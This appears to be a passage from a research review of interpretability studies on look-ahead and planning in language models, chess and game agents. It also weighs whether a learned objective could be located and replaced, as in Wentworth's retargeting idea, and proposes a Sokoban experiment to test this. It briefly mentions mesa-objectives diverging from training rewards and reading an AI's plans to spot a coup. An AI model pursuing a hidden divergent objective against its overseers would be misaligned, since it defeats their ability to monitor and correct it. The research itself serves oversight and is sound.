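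When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit", and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had been promoting other features that are active before comparisons, which helps explain why Haiku originally wrote "like". When the researchers injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, Haiku ended the line with that word. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

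They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

The change to "like" is good evidence for the second claim, because a representation of a later word affects an earlier one. It is less clear how common this is. The 70% figure counts only the last word, so it doesn't show how often the rest of the line adapted. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) objects that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

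### A rhyme that most models store but don't use

*Where's the Plan?* reports a broader test on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers collected 1,200 couplets written by Claude, removed the second line of each and had the models write their own. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the last word of the first line, the line break and the first words of the second line.

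In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme well, although the rhyming word comes about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing common tokens. Probes also predicted the rhyme better at the line break than at the first token after it, and this gap grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

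For the patching experiments, the researchers used five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word. One line of a pair might end in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear". They patched one token's activations from the second line into the run on the first, and counted how often the completion rhymed with "fear". They took 20 completions for each pair. Replacing the activations in all layers at once gave these rates:

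| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The middle column is weak evidence about planning. Replacing everything the model computes at "fright" is almost the same as changing the word, and a rhyme depends on the word it has to rhyme with. The last column is more informative because the line break is the same in both poems. Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B makes much use of what it stores there. Patching this model one layer at a time shows that the last word stops affecting the rhyme around layer 30 and the line break starts to affect it instead, with a peak of 63% at layer 33.

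In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there doesn't change the rhyme. Patching only the last word before the line break does change it, even in late layers, when the line break has already had a chance to store the original rhyme. These models therefore seem to follow the last word when the two places disagree. This is evidence against the objection that they use both places and that the unaltered last word makes up for the patched line break.

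Several checks support the result for Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the last word's activations with zeros, or with those from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the other rhyme. Steering gave the same pattern across the largest models, and at Gemma's line break it succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40. The researchers also traced the handover to five attention heads, which copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads carry between the two places changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, while patching random sets of heads had no effect. The estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of lines, and single pairs ranged from 40% to 90% at the best layer.

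Gemma may store "rhyme with *fear*" at the line break rather than a specific word, such as "appear". The experiment also measured only the rhyme at the end of the second line, not whether the words before it changed, and the prompts supplied the first few words of that line, such as "and hoped that". The patching therefore shows that the model carries a constraint forward and later satisfies it, but it doesn't establish the second claim.

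### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call the two parts of this test "forward planning" and "backward planning". In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. The model would still write "is" next, so the representation isn't guiding that choice. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, so only backward planning meets the second claim.

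Two studies tested for planning in couplets and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". To make a steering vector, they subtracted the average activations for one family from those for another, then multiplied the result by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line.

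In most models, steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with the patching results.

Maar and colleagues tested whether steering a model towards a new rhyme also changed the rest of the line. They removed the line's last word, gave the model the remaining words without the first line, and measured how often it completed them with the rhyme. For example, Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the test was how often it produced a word that rhymes with "light" when given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". In all 23 models, unsteered lines led to their intended rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the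 new rhyme at close to the same rate.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines of couplets. At the end of each first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymes about 60% of the time. Next, the researchers gave each model either its original second line or its steered one, without the last word, and kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line, so the steered line had apparently done little to prepare for it.

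The tests differ in what they can detect. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, and strong steering may produce the rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a small benefit from the right preparation. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test would detect even a slight tendency towards the rhyme. But it may also detect the poem's topic. They built the vector for "light" from lines ending in words that rhyme with it, so the vector may carry some of those words' meaning as well as their sound. A model steered towards the subject of light could easily write "golden" and then "light" without having planned either.

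The two results are compatible if the rhyme only weakly influences the middle of a line. Hanna and Ameisen traced the Qwen3 models' computations and found that the rhyme usually has little effect on how the larger models start the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound. There were a few exceptions. For example, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering the model with features like this on ordinary stories sometimes made it write a whole phrase ending in the chosen word.

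### "A" or "an"

The evidence for backward planning is stronger over one or two words. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word. The two smallest models always chose "a". The smallest model to choose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that need it had 14 billion parameters.

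In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero in cases the models had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the probability rose sharply, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features had no such effect. Sentences that need "a" were almost unaffected, probably because "a" is the default and doesn't depend on features for the later word.

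An "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, like the vector for "east" in the maze. To check, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting reduced the probability of the right article as often as it increased it. So the influence passes mostly through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

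Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. This is harder to argue for the second task, where the model has to write "there is 1 dog left" after working out that one dog remains. The verb depends on a number the model hasn't written yet, and the features for that number also affected the choice of verb. Smaller models often worked out the right number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

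Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" and "heart". Steering at the question mark changed the noun and shifted the balance between "a" and "an", in all 23 models. Steering can shift a model's choices even if they aren't usually right, so this result is consistent with the failures of the smallest Qwen3 models.

These experiments support the second claim more clearly than any of the work on couplets in open models. The reason to write "an" is the word "accountant", which the model hasn't written yet, rather than the bookkeeping the sentence describes. But the look-ahead and the plan are both limited to that one word.

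### Two candidates, but no sign of evaluation

The third claim holds for Haiku in at least one poem. Its "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the same time, and after one was suppressed, the model could still end the line with the other word. The other studies don't show anything comparable. A rhyme sound stored at the line break fits many words, but the model needn't represent any of them yet.

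These experiments don't show that Haiku evaluates the two candidates by working out what line each would lead to. A simpler process could favour "rabbit". Suppose the rhyme adds 3 to the scores of both words, and "carrot" adds another 2 to the score of "rabbit". A softmax over the scores of 5 and 3 then gives "rabbit" a probability of 88%. The network would combine two clues about the word without testing whether a good line could end with it.

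The injected words are weak evidence against evaluation. When "green" was injected, Haiku used it to end a couplet whose first line ends in "light", although the two words don't rhyme. A network that checked each candidate word against the poem's requirements might have rejected it. But the injection may have come after any such check, or been strong enough to override it, just as a head start led the network to take the longer route in Sokoban. The injections also don't bear on the fifth claim, because the researchers supplied the answer themselves.

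To test whether a model evaluates candidate words, researchers would need two that fit the rhyme and the topic equally well, only one of which can end an acceptable line. For instance, the prompt could require a second line of exactly five syllables that includes a particular long word, leaving room for a short rhyme but not a longer one. If the representation of the longer candidate weakened at the line break, and only when the prompt contained this requirement, the network would probably be checking what each word leads to. Researchers could then alter the result of that check while leaving the representations of both candidates intact, and see whether the model switches to the other word.

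## Does look-ahead show that the objective could be replaced?

Researchers have made a language model end a line with a word they chose, and made the Sokoban agent take a route they chose, but neither intervention changed the network's objective. For a network to work out its own plans for a different goal, it has to look ahead and also store its goal somewhere that an experimenter can change without breaking the planning.

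### What retargeting would require

Hubinger and colleagues include this storage in their definition of an optimizer, whose objective must be "explicitly represented within the system". They call the objective that a learned optimizer actually uses its mesa-objective, and the one an observer would infer from what the system does its behavioural objective. An observer could say that a bottle cap has the objective of keeping water in a bottle, but nothing inside the cap compares outcomes. Likewise, Leela's play fits the objective of winning at chess whether or not any part of the network represents winning.

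In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth assumes that an advanced AI will contain both a concept that corresponds to what we want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards many targets. Someone with good enough interpretability tools could then find both and make the concept the search's target.

This would remove what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the mismatch between the objective people trained a system on and the one it learned. People would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth also thinks the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expects people would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search is still forming.

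A network can look ahead, and even search, using mechanisms that work for only one target. Evidence of look-ahead therefore doesn't establish the second assumption, although it seems to support it.

### Two planners with the same look-ahead

The warehouse cart from the earlier example now has a slightly larger map. The upper and lower aisles each lead to a junction with one bay on the left and another on the right. One of the four bays holds a parcel and another holds a charging point. The cart has to choose an aisle now and choose whether to turn left or right later, at the junction.

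Two different planners could steer this cart. Each computes a number *t* for each junction, which is +1 for "turn left here", −1 for "turn right here" and 0 for "no reason to come here". Each then chooses an aisle by comparing the sizes of the two numbers:

log odds of the upper aisle = 2 |t(upper)| − 2 |t(lower)|

The planners differ only in how they compute *t*. Let P be 1 if the parcel is in the left bay, −1 if it is in the right bay and 0 if it is in neither. Let C be the same for the charging point. The fixed planner uses

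t = P

and has a separate copy of this rule for each junction. The adjustable planner uses

t = g₁P + g₂C

and reads the same stored pair *g* = (1, 0) at both junctions.

Suppose the parcel is in the upper left bay and the charging point in the lower right. Both planners compute *t* = 1 for the upper junction and 0 for the lower, so the log odds are 2. Each cart takes the upper aisle with 88% probability and later turns left.

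The look-ahead experiments can't distinguish these planners. As long as *g* is (1, 0), their values of *t* are identical on every map, so a probe for the later turn will score the same on both. On a corrupted map with the parcel in the lower left bay, the value of *t* for the upper junction is 0. In both planners, patching that value into the original run cuts the log odds of the upper aisle from 2 to 0, and its probability from 88% to 50%.

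Changing *g* to (0, 1) makes the adjustable planner compute 0 for the upper junction and −1 for the lower on the original map, so the cart heads for the lower aisle and turns right to the charging point. The same edit works on every map. The fixed planner has no *g* to edit, so someone would have to rewrite its rule at each junction. If they rewrote only the rule at the lower junction, the cart would be equally likely to go to the parcel or the charging point.

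Patching between maps would also miss *g*, because *g* is the same in all of them, and a probe can't be trained to predict something that never varies. The evidence from Leela and the Sokoban agent has the same limit. In every position Leela's task is to win, and in every level the agent's task is to fill the targets. If either network stored its objective in one place, these comparisons wouldn't find it.

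A trained network could be much harder to change than the fixed planner. Suppose parcels never lie in the bays beside the loading dock. A network trained to fetch parcels might learn to leave those bays out of its plans to save computation. If the charging point is in one of them, even replacing "parcel" with "charging point" throughout the network wouldn't produce a route there.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay expected trained networks to contain many such shortcuts, because training favours efficient computation. A network might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of its computation would go into generating good plans to compare. The commenter gave the example of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that ranks partial routes by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. If someone changes the goal, they have to change the estimate too.

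Wentworth replied that a general search process could generate its own estimates. In a maze, for example, it could ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as an estimate for any destination. He added that people take on new goals all the time, giving the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The commenter accepted that retargeting might work on a system that repeatedly calls one search process for different subproblems, but still expected search to play a smaller part than habits tuned to the training tasks.

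Another commenter gave an example that is harder to answer. Suppose the chess engine Stockfish had to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its knowledge of which moves tend to win would no longer help it choose what to examine, and someone would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth's reply works well when a new goal is just a new destination, but in chess a new goal changes which positions are good, and much of what Leela has learned is about which positions win.

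### Four things an intervention can change

Because a network can change course for several reasons, it matters what the experimenter altered. In the warehouse, four different interventions could send the cart to the lower right bay:

| What changes | How | Fixed planner | Adjustable planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan | Set *t* to 0 for the upper junction and −1 for the lower | Redirected | Redirected |
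| The observed target | Move the parcel to the lower right bay | Redirected | Redirected |
| The internal representation of the goal | Leave the parcel where it is, but alter the activations that record its location | Redirected | Redirected |
| The criterion | Change *g* to (0, 1) | Nothing to edit | Redirected |

We can tell the two planners apart only by changing the criterion. If we instead alter the recorded location of the parcel, the cart's objective is still to reach the parcel, but the network now has the wrong location for it. This can look like a change of criterion because the cart goes somewhere new and finds its own way there. The difference hardly matters if we only want to send the cart to a particular place, but it does matter for goals that no parcel location can express, such as "avoid both bays" or "take the route with the fewest people in it".

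Bush and colleagues changed a Sokoban agent's plan by steering it, but the agent kept filling the same targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the plan, by editing the path channels.

Cruz found that some attention heads in Leela behave differently when checkmate is near. This doesn't show that the heads hold Leela's objective, because checkmate is a feature of particular lines of play as well as the way a player wins. Removing what a head such as L12H12 carries between the squares of a line interferes with the plan, or with the evidence for it. To show that a head holds the objective, someone would have to edit it so that Leela played well for a different result, such as forcing a stalemate, and nobody has reported anything like this.

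Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela against its late preference for safe moves. This comes closer to changing the criterion, since it alters how much weight one consideration gets. But it helps Leela find wins that its training already favoured, rather than giving it a new goal.

### A maze network with a movable goal

A network can also be partly redirected even when there is no evidence that it looks ahead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that walks through mazes to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes still heads for the top right.

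To find out what decides whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two split at some square. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always answering yes. One of these, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This would be odd in a system that chose between the goals purely by comparing route lengths, because cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away.

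About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that mark the location of the cheese. They then replaced the values in those 11 with values from other mazes. The network's most probable action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry some other information too.

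Next, Mini and colleagues tried to choose the destination themselves. They set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value at the position they wanted the network to go to. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the network's probability for each step of the direct path to the chosen square. Their score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

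On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score over all destinations was 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. These scores are averages per step, so small differences compound over a long path. If the network had a 0.647 probability of taking each step of a ten-step path, it would complete the path without a detour or pause only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time.

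Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the network's usual path to the top right corner. In some mazes, the network ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "retargetable". In this report's terms, they changed the internal representation of the goal but not the criterion. Another of their experiments fits this reading. They subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Removing this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the vector a second time had no effect. If the vector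 set how strongly the network pursued cheese, adding more of it should strengthen the pursuit.

The researchers had more success strengthening the network's other tendency, which was to go to the top right corner. They made a corner vector by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable corner was higher up. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The researchers could therefore partly adjust the balance between two goals the network had learned in training, but this falls far short of giving it a new goal.

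None of these experiments tests for look-ahead. The network has to pick the branch that leads to the cheese, so it may well compute some of the route, but Mini and colleagues didn't try to decode or alter the route's later steps. A thermostat is a simpler system whose objective can be replaced, and it doesn't represent anything about the future. Turning the dial gives it a new target temperature, and it works just as well for the new one.

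### Later attempts to edit a goal

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a 2024 project update, proposes a more demanding experiment. A small agent would learn to collect keys of certain colours. The researcher would then edit the agent, without retraining it, to collect keys of a colour it had never learned to pursue.

The update covers only the preparation for this. The agent moved around a 4-by-4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. Training alternated between phases that rewarded it for the purple key and phases that rewarded it for the blue one. At first, the agent needed more than one phase to learn either task. Later, it usually reached an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95, out of a maximum of about 1, by the end of each phase. According to the update, this suggests that the agent has a separate goal component that training can switch quickly.

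That is possible, but the agent's reward was low again at the start of each phase and recovered only with further training. This training might have changed many weights throughout the network. Collecting a key on such a small grid also requires little planning, so the agent might be switching between two sets of simple responses.

*Searching for Goals* (2025) reports a full attempt, inspired by Wentworth's essay, in a richer game, Craftax. This two-dimensional game is modelled on Minecraft, and an agent has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Having many subgoals might lead a network to develop planning machinery that it can use for different goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

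Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted with high accuracy which subgoal it would pursue, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. The agent's surroundings and inventory often made it obvious what to do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

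Such a small change was enough, which suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed. But the new weights came from training on the new task, so the agent's existing machinery didn't work out how to pursue a new goal on its own. The agent also seemed to have separate sets of weights for different goals instead of one shared place for the active goal. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that are partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-term reasoning. A forum version of the same work, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, calls the research preliminary.

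Although the probes and steering failed, the network could still store a goal that is hard to read with a linear probe. The result also provides little evidence about networks that plan, since this one showed little sign of planning. *Searching for Goals* reports that the Sokoban agent does plan over long distances, but that its environment makes retargeting infeasible.

### Is the Sokoban agent a learned optimizer?

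Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban agent settles whether learned optimizers that act as agents exist. They mention an earlier candidate, transformers that perform linear regression on examples in their input, but regression doesn't involve pursuing a goal through a series of actions. Their own agent builds and selects paths for the boxes, though nobody programmed it to.

They also point out that the strengths of the paths don't appear to include the step penalty in the training reward. This supports their claim in one respect, because it suggests that the network selects paths by its own criterion, which matches the reward in most levels. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this kind of gap between a network's criterion and its training reward, although here it is harmless.

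The missing penalty also counts against the idea that the objective could be replaced. The agent's preference for short routes is part of what Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective. That preference comes from which path connects first, and no stored number represents it. To make the agent give distance more or less weight, an experimenter would have to change how its paths grow. This part of the objective is built into how the agent constructs its plan, as in the fixed planner.

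The other part of the objective is getting boxes onto targets. The network receives a target as a red pixel. Each of the three layers has its own input kernels that respond to targets, and the eight entity channels mark targets separately. The meaning of "target" therefore seems to be spread over many weights, which would all have to change together for the agent to push boxes onto another kind of square.

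Swapping two colours before the board reaches the first layer would probably redirect the network, but it does this by changing the target the network observes. The same swap would redirect any Sokoban player, including one that had memorised every level.

Taufeeque and colleagues report no experiment that gives the agent a new objective. They hope their work will encourage research into identifying a model's goal, so that people can monitor and correct it. An intermediate step would be to edit the eight channels to mark an empty square as a target and see whether the agent plans a route for a box to that square. If it did, the result would be roughly comparable to the one for the maze network, with the important difference that researchers already know how the Sokoban agent builds its plans.

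Wentworth suggested that people would have to retarget a system during training. Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of their agent and found that the competition between directions had taken shape by about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. After that, the connections grew stronger but kept the same pattern. Researchers could therefore have located at least this part of the machinery early, edited it, and checked whether the edit survived further training.

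### Jenner's view of the safety relevance

Erik Jenner, who led the first study of look-ahead in Leela, gave a personal view in the post announcing it that the results are "only mildly useful for AI safety". The usual safety arguments about learned search concern a general-purpose search with a compact representation of its objective, or a "goal slot". Jenner and colleagues didn't look for one in Leela, and Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that one exists. Any search in Leela would probably rely heavily on chess knowledge, and could work without any representation of the objective of winning.

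A reader replied that a goal slot may not be necessary. If people could read the future actions that justify an AI's present ones, they might notice that it was preparing a coup, however it stored its objective. Jenner agreed that the post might have overemphasized explicit objectives, but explained why the methods might not work outside chess. Look-ahead is more useful in chess than in many other tasks, and the states and actions in chess are simple and known in advance. Researchers can also use stronger engines to find the right reason for a move. For an AI acting in the real world, there may be no examples where anyone knows for certain why it acted as it did.

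As a test case, Jenner also considered whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning. Jenner didn't think the results so far could settle this, but was reasonably optimistic that a lot of further work could. In the later interview with Filan, Jenner said that similar work on language models would be much harder, but probably more relevant to safety.

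The reader's idea of reading a plan to detect danger requires that the plan be decodable and that the network act on it. Wentworth's idea of correcting the objective would require much more. The Sokoban agent meets both conditions for detecting danger, even if its objective turns out to be impossible to replace.

### A test for a replaceable objective

A decisive experiment would combine the colour test with a game that requires planning. Suppose researchers train an agent on a version of Sokoban with red, blue, green and yellow targets. At the start of each level, a signal indicates whether to fill the red, blue or green ones. Filling yellow targets never earns a reward. In this game, unlike ordinary Sokoban, it would be useful for the network to store its current goal separately. Comparing its activations on levels with different signals would show researchers where to look for that goal.

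The researchers would then make one edit meant to set the goal to yellow. They would choose its location and size on one set of levels and keep both the same on all the others. They couldn't use the solution to any level to make the edit, and they would have to leave all the other weights unchanged. The test levels should be new, and many should contain traps, so that an agent that simply pushes the nearest box towards the nearest yellow target would fail.

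To score the result, we need to know how often the agent fills the yellow targets by accident, and how well an agent trained for that goal would do:

share of competence kept = (edited − original) / (trained − original)

If the original agent succeeds in 10% of levels, an agent trained on yellow targets succeeds in 90%, and the edited agent succeeds in 70%, then the edit has achieved 60 of the possible 80 percentage points of improvement, or 75%. The comparison with a trained agent matters because some new goals may be harder than the original.

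A high score would still leave room for simpler explanations. For example, *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) takes a network trained only to reach a goal square and fits vectors that are added to its activations to make it prefer one of two routes. A vector fitted to behaviour in this way could act on any part of the network that affects the route, including the final scores for each action. The study also adapts older methods, which contrast the activations recorded on one route with those recorded on the other. Because the agent stands on different squares along the two routes, this contrast may partly encode where the agent is rather than what it prefers.

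The Sokoban experiment would therefore need further checks:

| Check | Expected result if the edit replaced the criterion | Simpler explanation it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the same edit on levels that require different first moves | The agent starts correctly in each | The edit favours one direction |
| Apply the edit, but hold the path channels at the values they had without it | The agent follows its old plan | The edit acts on the moves directly |
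| Decode the colours of the targets after the edit | Yellow still reads as yellow, and red as red | The edit disguises yellow targets as red ones |
| Put a wall across the new route | The agent finds another way to a yellow target | The edit wrote in a particular route |

The second check resembles Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with "a" and "an", in which they boosted the feature for a later word while holding the other features fixed. Researchers can run this check only if they know where the plan is stored, so the Sokoban agent is a better subject than Leela for now.

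At least one of the new goals shouldn't be a destination. For example, the researchers could add grey squares that make the agent lose a full point when it crosses them, and try to edit the agent so that it avoids them when a detour would lose fewer points. An agent that selects whichever path connects first doesn't compute a total for each path, so it has nowhere to add this penalty. It might still pass the test if the edit slowed the growth of paths across grey squares in proportion to the penalty. That would be a real change in the agent's criterion for choosing a path, even though the network never calculates a route's value.

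We would learn less if the edit failed, because the researchers might have edited the wrong place or used the wrong pattern for "yellow". To estimate how likely this is, they could first use the same method to switch the agent from red to blue while leaving the signal at red. If that works but the switch to yellow doesn't, the agent can probably choose among the goals it was trained on but can't take a new one. If the switch from red to blue also fails, the method isn't good enough for us to conclude anything about the agent.
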